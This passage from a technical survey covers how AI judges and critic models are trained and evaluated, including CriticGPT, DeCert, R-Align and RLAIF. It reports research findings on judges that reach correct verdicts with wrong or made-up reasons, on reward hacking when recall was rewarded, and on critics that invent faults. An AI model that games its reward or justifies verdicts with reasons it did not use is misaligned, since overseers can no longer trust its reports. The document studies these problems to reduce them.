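Rewarding only the final answer works better in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to reach the right number by chance. When Wang, Wang and colleagues examined solutions to 500 mathematics problems, they very rarely found a correct answer with invalid reasoning. They note that developers often remove true/false and multiple-choice questions from mathematical training data, or rewrite them to make them harder to guess. Developers can't do this with a comparison, because it always has two options.

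Guessing could account for many correct verdicts. If a judge found the real reason in half of all pairs and guessed on the rest, its verdict would be right 75% of the time, and a third of those correct verdicts would be lucky guesses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often AI judges agree with the human label but give a flawed critique. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each judge's critique matched the human-written ones in HelpSteer3-Preference. Among verdicts that agreed with the human label, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Their summary gives a range of 20–30%, but the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 are higher.

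*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more judges on the same dataset. Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments on each pair into one reference explanation, then checked whether each judge had identified the main reasons in that explanation.

| Judge | Verdict agrees with the human label | Share of those verdicts with reasons that don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
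| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| RM-R1 32B, Qwen version | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek version | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges agree with the human labels at similar rates, but they differ greatly in how often their reasons match the humans' reasons. This difference can affect training. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against Qwen3-14B and against RRM-32B, another reasoning judge. The policy improved with Qwen3-14B but got worse with RRM-32B, even though RRM-32B predicted the human labels slightly better.

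The result for Gemini 3 Pro deserves little weight, since it wrote the reference explanations and also judged what matched them. The other figures are more informative, but people checked only 53 of Gemini's judgments. Gemini agreed well with them, scoring 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Lai and colleagues also say that extended reasoning reduces the problem. It did for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with extended reasoning (29.5%) than without it (24.9%). All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones generally did better, so the rates may be lower for the best judges now.

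The Qwen version of RM-R1 gave the right verdict with matching reasons for 50.4% of all pairs. On the remaining pairs, its verdict was right almost exactly half the time, which looks very much like guessing. RRM-32B got 64% of the remaining pairs right, so it must have been responding to something that helps to predict preferences. This could be a superficial feature such as length, or a sound reason that the annotators didn't mention.

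Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to split human explanations into individual reasons. They asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs and list five reasons, and had another model count how many of the human reasons appeared in each list. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips. The advertisements had to encourage people to play in advance to relieve stress and keep to a "count limit" of 100. The annotator preferred the second of two sets. The first set left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, although the second omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 model chose the second set and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second set but found none of them. It praised that set for its emojis, clear labels and a heading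 that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

The example also shows a weakness in using human explanations as the standard. The user didn't say whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words, so one of the annotator's main objections depends on how the limit is read. Annotators for this dataset explained their choices in a sentence or two, so a judge could easily find a real fault they had left out. A result of 40% therefore doesn't mean the other 60% of a model's reasons were wrong.

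Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same choice. They argue this matters little in practice, because the strongest judges usually match the reference explanations. The low mismatch rates for GPT-5 and Claude give this some support, since neither model wrote the references. But the explanations could also match because strong models share a view of what counts as a good reason.

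Wang, Liu and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where a judge reaches the right verdict but gives wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so it can pursue a different goal later. Their results don't show this, since a judge that has learned a shortcut, or that guesses and then writes a plausible explanation, would also give wrong reasons for right verdicts.

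### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

If the label does not penalize bad reasons, training on it could also make them more common. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this happened when they rewarded their judge only for correct verdicts. The judge recovered 25% of the human points before reinforcement learning and 21% afterwards. On a separate set of creative writing examples, the figure fell from 24% to 17%.

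The judge also gave different kinds of reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Unverifiable claims and comments about style also became more common. Wang, Liu and colleagues think this happened because checking an answer carefully did little to increase the reward, so the judge relied instead on easier cues that predicted the label about as well.

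R-Align's results are less consistent. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, verdict-only training raised agreement with the human labels from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, agreement stayed at 72.9% and the share with mismatched reasons fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. On two other datasets, mismatches increased by about nine points for the larger judge and by one or two for the smaller one, but those datasets had no human explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a justification for each label. Overall, the evidence suggests that verdict-only training often worsens the reasons and seldom improves them much, though the effect varies widely in size.

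Lai and colleagues then rewarded the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons matched the reference. This cut the 14-billion-parameter judge's share of mismatches to 29.2%, with agreement on verdicts at 76.3%. The method depends on good reference explanations, and a model wrote most of the ones used in training. Other researchers, including Li and colleagues, train judges on human-written critiques, but few comparison datasets include them.

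### Ranking judgements that reach the same verdict

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to improve a judge's reasons without reference explanations. They argue that a valid explanation can differ from a human one, and that similarity to a human explanation doesn't rule out unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, instead checks whether an explanation justifies the verdict it accompanies.

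For each labelled pair, DeCert collects eight judgements, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. It gives each judgement three scores between 0 and 1. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports the judge's claims and whether its conclusions follow from them. Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the answers the judge discusses. A language model identifies these differences from the prompt and both answers, without seeing the judgement. Decision support measures whether the valid points are enough to justify the verdict.

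DeCert multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. A judgement with 0.9 for soundness, 0.9 for coverage and 0.1 for decision support gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.63. Accurate observations therefore cannot make up for a verdict that doesn't follow from them. The total score for a judgement is

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + \lambda Q}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

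where $Q$ is the quality of the explanation and $O$ is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a correct verdict with a worthless explanation scores 0.67, and a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation scores 0.33. A correct verdict always ranks above a wrong one, so the human label still takes priority.

The main difference from verdict-only training comes when all eight judgements are correct. GRPO would get no training signal from such a group if the only reward were for the verdict. DeCert pairs the judgement with the best explanation and the one with the worst, if the gap between them is large enough, and uses DPO to train the judge to prefer the better one. About 3,000 of its 8,000 training pairs come from these all-correct groups.

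Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge made the same choice when the order of the answers was reversed. With the full method, the share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Unsupported claims that one answer was more correct remained common, falling from 35.0% to 25.1%.

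DeCert still relies on language models to identify which differences matter and check whether a judge has described them correctly. They may be poor at this without a human explanation for comparison. In a small test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 73% of 49 critiques as sound or flawed on its own, and up to 94% when it could compare them with human critiques. GPT-4o mini classified only 27% correctly on its own. DeCert breaks the task into smaller checks, which may be easier, but its criteria also come from a language model. For general questions, correctness and instruction following each count for 30% of the comparison, but the annotators who chose the preferred answers may have weighed them differently.

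Sun and colleagues also tested whether a judge's reasons depend on what the answers contain. They changed an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs, then checked whether the judge's explanation changed too. DeCert raised the share of explanations that changed from 64.5% to 88.9% for a judge based on Llama, and from 87.2% to 93.4% for one based on Qwen. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the explanation reflects how the judge reached its verdict. A judge could choose an answer for its length and still describe the evidence accurately.

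## Training a critic on human-written criticism and corrections

Critic-RM trains a critic on a model's own critiques, keeping only those that agree with annotators' choices between answers. The alternative is to ask people to describe the faults they see or correct the answer. This takes far longer than choosing between two answers, so these datasets are smaller. Annotators who write critiques can still overlook a serious fault or complain about a trivial one.

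### Imitating people's criticism

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Annotators wrote and answered over 6,000 questions about such aspects of more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

In one example, the narrator of a story describes going on adventures with a quiet king. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, but the narrator calls the king "Minecraft Steve" in their last words. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game setting, and the revised summary did.

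A single model learned to write the answers, criticise them and carry out several related tasks.

| Task | What the model produces | Training examples from summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary on the requested topic | 6,235 |
| Detect a flaw | Yes or no, given an answer | 31,279 |
| Criticise | A description of one fault in the answer | 15,277 |
| Judge a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful | 41,724 |
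| Revise | A better answer, with a critique to follow in about half of cases | 14,323 |

OpenAI collected these examples in rounds. It first trained a model on the annotators' summaries, then asked annotators to criticise and revise that model's answers, so the critic learned from faults that models produce. A later model wrote critiques for the annotators to judge. Annotators described one fault at a time, starting with the most important, and graded it as minor, medium, major or critical. They had to write at least one critique for any answer they rated below 7 out of 7.

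Saunders and colleagues used one model for every task so that the critic had the same knowledge as the model writing the answers. They trained it only with supervised fine-tuning, and acknowledge that this method is unlikely to produce criticisms that no annotator would have made.

A critic trained on human-written critiques can still identify faults that a particular annotator misses. In one experiment, annotators listed all the faults they could find in a summary, and some of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults. Most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they used. For summaries written by the model, the share in which annotators found any fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

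Annotators could have been accepting plausible but mistaken complaints. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other annotators found that flaw 27 ± 5% of the time on their own and 45 ± 5% with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid, compared with 71% of the aided ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Based on these figures, invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, because annotators wrote more critiques overall.

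The largest increases were in minor faults and in complaints about missing content. The texts were also longer than those used in training, and annotators had been told to read only as much as they needed. Annotators who read more carefully might have gained less from the critic, whose critiques were helpful less often than human ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that summaries aren't very hard for people to judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a critic helps when an answer is too hard for the annotator to judge.

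### Flaws a model can detect but not describe

A model may detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged which critiques were valid and how serious the faults were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious fault. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about their quality that its critiques leave out.

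With summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its advantage changed little as models became more capable. It also did better on a logic puzzle whose answers a program could check. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

Saunders and colleagues interpret the gap on summaries as a sign that large models have relevant knowledge they don't express in critiques. Some of this knowledge may be useless in a critique. They point out that a model could recognise the writing style of an annotator whose summaries often had flaws, and so predict a flaw without identifying one.

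The opposite can happen too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained separate models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still described the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A low estimated chance of a flaw is therefore a poor reason to skip the critique.

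### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues were mainly interested in the critics. Their model, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4 family model that reads a programming question and an answer, then writes comments about possible problems, each attached to a quote from the code. OpenAI trained it much as it trained InstructGPT, except that people ranked critiques instead of answers.

For most of the training, a contractor first edited code from ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug. In the paper's example, ChatGPT had written a function to make a list of separate empty lists. The contractor changed it so that every entry referred to the same list, so adding an item to one would add it to all. The function still looked reasonable, and its output would look right until someone changed an entry.

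The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught it all three times, they tried a subtler bug. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was their own description of the bug. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed any other serious problem, made a petty complaint or invented a problem. They also scored its overall quality relative to the others. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques generously, though they sometimes preferred a model's.

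OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used PPO to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI also trained the reward model on ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data. Dividing the paper's total token counts by its average lengths gives about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones in the critique data, although the paper describes altered code as the large majority.

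### Why a known bug makes rankings more consistent

Suppose an annotator has to rank two critiques of unfamiliar code. One is that the program mishandles dates before 1970, and the other is that a variable name is unclear. The first is better if it is true, but checking could take a long time. Both critiques may also miss a worse problem that the annotator hasn't noticed.

An annotator who knows about one bug can at least check which critiques mention it, and two annotators with the same description of the bug are more likely to rank the critiques the same way. In McAleese and colleagues' evaluation data, contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained an invented problem. They often disagreed about which critique was better overall when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer from ChatGPT. They agreed much more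 when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description.

Inserting a bug also guarantees that the answer contains a fault. Many ordinary answers have no serious fault, so the best available critique may be the one whose minor complaints are least annoying.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse at finding both inserted bugs and ChatGPT's own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model. The shortage of serious faults may also have contributed. Their experiment didn't separate the two explanations. GPT-4, rather than people, scored these critiques.

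A drawback of this method is that people don't insert the same bugs that models write. The inserted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to find. Before OpenAI added a search procedure, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### Missed faults and invented faults

CriticGPT found substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look up documentation, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

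McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the programming libraries involved, and some of the bugs were difficult. Other programmers could surely have done better, but these reviewers were typical of the people whose labels OpenAI was using. Even ChatGPT without special training found more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

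The advantage was smaller for mistakes that ChatGPT itself had made. The paper's abstract reports that people preferred model critiques to human critiques in 63% of these cases. OpenAI's web page announcing the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also gives 63%, but for CriticGPT compared with ChatGPT. The paper's detailed results support both statements, as people preferred CriticGPT to human reviewers 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT 62.7%. An annotator had already caught all these mistakes, which probably made the test easier for people.

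CriticGPT also reported nonexistent problems more often than people did. In one example, at least one of its three comments on a person's code for encrypting and decrypting text described a problem that didn't exist. A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to include a false or petty complaint. This is a trade-off between recall, the share of real faults that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are correct.

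OpenAI adjusted the balance with a search procedure. CriticGPT first wrote four versions of a critique, and the reward model kept the best two. CriticGPT then extended each of these in four ways by quoting another passage and commenting on it, and the process repeated. After four rounds there were 28 candidates, and OpenAI chose the critique $c$ with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \alpha\, n(c)$$

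where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $n(c)$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\alpha$ controls the preference for longer critiques. A larger $\alpha$ finds more bugs and invents more problems. Without the search, CriticGPT was cautious enough to miss more of ChatGPT's own mistakes than ordinary ChatGPT did.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training a policy. A missed bug lets a bad answer keep a high rating, while an invented one may lower the rating of a good answer. To compare the effects of these errors properly, OpenAI would have had to collect separate human labels for each setting and train a policy on each set of labels.

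Pairing the critic with a person also reduced false complaints. Contractors received CriticGPT's comments and could edit them, delete them or add their own. They mostly kept or deleted comments and added few. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though more than critiques by people working alone. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, other contractors preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, close to the figure for CriticGPT alone.

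Help from a critic made no significant difference on a harder task. Contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect they gave the critic too little computation, since they generated many solutions to get working ones but used only one critique for each solution.

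OpenAI has since put a critic into routine use. Trębacz's (2025) talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes a model that reviews every change OpenAI's developers propose to the company's code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. Developers can react to a false complaint, but they usually won't know about a bug that both they and the model missed, so this figure is a better measure of precision than of recall. The reviewer worked much better when it could read the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. CriticGPT's tests had used short, self-contained pieces of code.

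### Answers that one annotator had rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for mistakes in ChatGPT's training data. They ran it, without the search procedure, on a large portion of the answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever the critique identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique.

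In 24% of the reviewed cases, the person said the critique had found a problem serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called "flawless".

The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT flagged a problem, so it isn't an estimate of how many "flawless" answers were faulty. The paper doesn't say that the 6% comes from the same group. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, and people would have found just as many faulty answers without it. CriticGPT would still have been useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but the comparison wouldn't show that reading a critique helped people find faults.

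Some of the reported faults may also have been false. OpenAI acknowledges that annotators sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about an invented problem, and these answers had no known bug to check against. Choosing critiques that the reward model scored highly made reviews more likely to find a problem and reduced the number of invented problems.

### Criticism from forums and paid experts

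CriticGPT needed contractors who could write convincing bugs, but an earlier critic learned partly from criticism that people had already posted online. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes this critic, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta trained on about 8,000 examples. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 question-based Reddit communities. The team treated replies to an answer as possible critiques.

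Many replies were jokes or further questions, so the team searched for phrases such as "beg to differ" and for answers whose authors had edited them after a reply. It also used votes as a rough substitute for expert checking. A reply that called an answer wrong had to score above 2 and higher than the answer. This rule favours criticism that readers find convincing, which will sometimes be wrong.

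The other 1,317 examples came from expert reviewers at a language services company, at a quoted price of $8 each. They criticised summaries and answers to reasoning questions, and the team gave them a correct answer for comparison, which made mistakes easier to spot, as with an inserted bug. In one case, a recipe for modelling clay called for "baking power". The reviewer worked out that the writer had probably meant baking powder, and explained that the recipe needed baking soda.

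People compared Shepherd's critiques with those of other models on 352 questions. Shepherd won 49.6% of its comparisons with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), effectively a tie, and 59.7% of those with SelFee, a model of the same size trained on 178,000 ChatGPT-generated examples. Shepherd's dataset was less than a twentieth the size of SelFee's, which suggests that the source of the criticism mattered more than the amount. In a smaller test scored by GPT-4, Shepherd also improved as the team added more expert examples.

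Although Shepherd and ChatGPT tied, Shepherd more often received the top score, given to critiques with a correct verdict and very useful suggestions, and also more often misjudged whether an answer was correct. For example, it rejected an answer stating that frogs eat insects and that some species also eat fruit. It claimed that some frogs are herbivores that live mainly on plants, so a policy that followed this critique would have made its answer worse.

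### Learning from edits

An edited answer gives a model an example of how to act on criticism. The HelpSteer3 dataset contains feedback on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461 answers. One group of annotators wrote the feedback, and another used it to make the edits. Wang and colleagues used the dataset to fine-tune one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write feedback and another to edit answers.

At first, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. None of the human editors had done this. The team thinks the cause was how supervised fine-tuning measures error. Human editors usually kept most of the opening of an answer, so a model that copied the original would predict most of those tokens correctly.

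To stop the model from copying answers instead of editing them, the team used poor edits from early in the project, when some editors ignored the feedback. For each of 3,274 answers, the team paired a good edit with one of these poor edits and, separately, with the unchanged answer. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to prefer the good edit, and reinforcement learning against that reward model stopped the copying.

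Wang and colleagues then tested whether the two trained models improved answers from another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. They used AlpacaEval, which contains fairly easy requests, and Arena Hard, which contains difficult ones. Both use automatic scoring.

| How the answer was revised | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| The original model criticised and revised its own answer | 64.6 | 84.6 |
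| Trained feedback model, with the original model revising | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Trained editing model without any feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Both trained models, before reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Both trained models, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The team concludes that feedback helps with difficult requests but isn't needed for easy ones. The results fit this conclusion, but the differences on Arena Hard are only about two points, and each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. The gain was much clearer for a weaker starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

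Saunders and colleagues also found that critiques didn't always help with revision. Their larger models made better revisions with a critique than without one, but only when the models wrote several critiques and used the one they rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and choosing the best may have worked better still. Their smaller models gained little or nothing from revising.

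The feedback model had also learned to praise answers, and many of its comments described an answer's quality without suggesting any improvement. Only about two in ten comments were useful criticisms, so the team had to generate 64 to get about 16 useful ones, which it selected by counting words such as "however" and "lack". The human annotators had written about how helpful each answer was overall, so training the model to imitate them did not specifically teach it to concentrate on faults.

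With more drafts, more feedback and a newer model to choose the best result, the system reached 92.7 on Arena Hard, slightly above DeepSeek R1 as of March 2025. Human annotators saw a smaller benefit. Eight annotators, three per prompt, compared answers from a large-scale version of the system with the original model's answers on 50 prompts. The team left out six prompts on which at least one annotator rejected both answers. On average, the annotators preferred the revised answer on 16 of the other 44 prompts and the original on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

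A critique that helps one model revise may not help another. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore trains a critic for a particular policy and rewards the critic only when the policy follows its advice and improves on the point the critic raised.

### Rewarding a judge for finding the same faults

HelpSteer3's written feedback has also become training data for AI judges that compare two answers. In a method Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed in January 2026, a judge gets the usual reward for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique makes enough of the same main points as the human critique. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique. GPT-5 mini extracts and compares the points.

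The team measured the match with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's points that also appear in the human critique, and recall is the share of the human critique's points that also appear in the judge's. Recall alone had given the best single result in a small test, but the team found that rewarding it tended to encourage reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. A judge can increase its recall just by making more points, while F1 also penalises points the annotators didn't make.

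Both small models the team trained on HelpSteer3 predicted human preferences better with this bonus than with a reward for the verdict alone. The bonus requires a human critique, so for pairs without one the team trained another model to predict the reward from the question, the answers and the judge's critique.

*EnGRICH*, from October 2026, tries to preserve more detail when it extends human criticism to new data. Li and colleagues used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference. A large language model first turned the human critiques into lists of key points. A second model learned to write such a list for any pair of answers, and a third learned to label each key point as correctly covered, missing or incorrect in a judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is

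$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so a mistake costs more than an omission. Suppose the list for the two answers about the sea has three points: answer A is wrong about fish, answer B has four sentences, and answer B doesn't end with a question. A judge that notices the false claim, ignores the number of sentences and says that B ends with a question has one point under each label, and scores 0.4.

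The labels can also help when all of the judge's attempts choose the wrong answer, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. EnGRICH picks one of these attempts and shows the judge which key points it missed or got wrong, without revealing which answer people preferred. If the judge's next attempt chooses correctly, it replaces the failed one, so GRPO can learn from the difference between it and the remaining wrong attempts.

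Li and colleagues report better results than other training methods on all seven benchmarks. These benchmarks score a judge's choices, so they test its critiques only indirectly. For the 48,000 comparisons without human critiques, the model that writes the key points also learns from choices. It gets a higher reward when its list gives higher scores to critiques with the right verdict than to those with the wrong one. It learns what a person would have criticised from the other 12,000 comparisons, which have human critiques.

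The two methods also treat invented faults differently. If the judge falsely claimed that answer B used the forbidden word "mineral", EnGRICH's score would stay at 0.4, because none of the key points concerns that word. The F1 score used by Wang, Wang and colleagues would fall, but it would fall just as much if the judge pointed out a real fault that the annotators had missed.

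## Using an AI judge in place of human annotators

The judges described so far learned from people's choices or criticism before they replaced annotators. A general language model can also compare two answers without this training if given a suitable prompt. Researchers began labelling training data this way in 2022, largely to save time and money. People still influence the labels, but less directly, by writing the judge's instructions, checking its verdicts on a sample, or supplying the examples it starts from.

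### How an AI judge labels a pair

Training a policy on an AI judge's preferences is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe the prompts they used at Google. A prompt begins with instructions, which may only ask which answer is better or may resemble the detailed guidelines that annotators receive. A few worked examples can follow. The request and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2, come next, and the prompt ends with words such as "Preferred Response=", so that the next token is the verdict.

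The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Lee and colleagues could get a label without having it write "1" or "2". They took the probabilities of those two tokens and rescaled them to sum to one. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.6, the label would be one-third for the first answer and two-thirds for the second. This is called a soft label, and it shows how strongly the judge favours one answer, which a single annotator's choice does not.

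A reward model can learn from soft labels with a small change to the Bradley–Terry loss. If $q$ is the judge's probability for the first answer and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when the gap is $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the label. The best gap is therefore 0.41 points for a label of 0.6 and 2.2 points for a label of 0.9. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

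Judges can also give reasons before the verdict. Lee and colleagues asked the model to explain which answer was better, added the explanation to the prompt, and then read the two probabilities. With short instructions, this raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. However, the model usually names the better answer in its explanation, and then gives that answer a probability close to 1. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had this problem in *Constitutional AI*. They restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because their policy otherwise learned to give more extreme answers.

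Bai and colleagues also gave the judge a written principle for each comparison, drawn at random from a set of 16. One was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. They found that varying the principle made the resulting reward model more robust than using a single one, although they based this on reading samples.

More elaborate prompts don't always help. When Lee and colleagues added eight worked examples to their detailed instructions for judging summaries, the AI judge's agreement with people fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 different explanations also lowered agreement, whereas Bai and colleagues saw a small improvement from averaging five. Since the best prompt is hard to predict, developers need at least some human labels to choose one.

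A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each answer during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by its probability. If the judge gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the score would be 7.5. This method requires running the judge on every answer the policy writes, but the scores don't depend on a reward model trained on an earlier policy's answers. With judges of the same size, people preferred summaries from this method to those from the method with a reward model 60% of the time.

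### Position bias and self-preference

AI judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by having three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model compare pairs of summaries in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Chose the same position both times | Position it usually chose in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
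| PaLM 2 S (small) | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

The usual remedy is to average the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose that, without any position bias, the judge's log-odds in favour of answer B about the sea would be $\theta$, and that putting an answer first adds $b$ to the log-odds in its favour. The averaged label for B is then

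$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\theta + b) + \sigma(\theta - b)\big]$$

If $\theta$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1.5, B gets a probability of 0.88 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. The average is 0.57, so B still wins, but an unbiased judge would have given it 0.62. As long as the bias is equally strong in both orders, the average always favours the right answer. But if $b$ were 5, the average would be about 0.503, which is almost no preference.

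Other researchers use the second comparison as a check and count the pair as a tie or a failure if the verdict changes. *Reward Engine* (2026) still describes model judges as sensitive to position and presentation, although the studies it cites as evidence are from 2023 and 2024.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote or that resemble what it would have written. Reversing the order of the answers doesn't help, because the preference depends on the text. Self-preference can affect training whenever one model both writes and judges answers, and testing when a judge compares a policy trained to imitate that judge with one that wasn't. To detect it, developers can measure the judge's agreement with people separately for its own answers and for other models' answers.

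### What the early studies still took from people

Bai and colleagues replaced human labels only for judging which of two answers was less harmful. They started with a model that human feedback had trained to be helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, repeating this four times. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and larger models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without critiquing them first. Fine-tuning a base model on the rewritten answers produced the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

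An AI judge then labelled 182,831 pairs of this policy's answers for harmlessness. The reward model learned from these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People had also written 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and the researchers had written the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) at Stanford wanted to simulate annotators, including their inconsistency, so that researchers could try out training methods before paying for human labels. They built 13 simulated annotators by varying the OpenAI model used as judge, the prompt's layout and the examples in it. For training, they also reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. To test whether the simulation was realistic, they paid crowdworkers to compare answers to 10,000 instructions and trained policies on those labels too. They hired only crowdworkers who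 had agreed with the team on more than 70% of test questions.

Lee and colleagues came closest to directly replacing human annotators with an AI judge. They took existing human comparisons of summaries and chatbot replies, had PaLM 2 L label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The AI version still drew on people's judgement, because the researchers first fine-tuned the summarization policy on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and they used 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task to choose the judge's prompt.

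### How often the judges matched people

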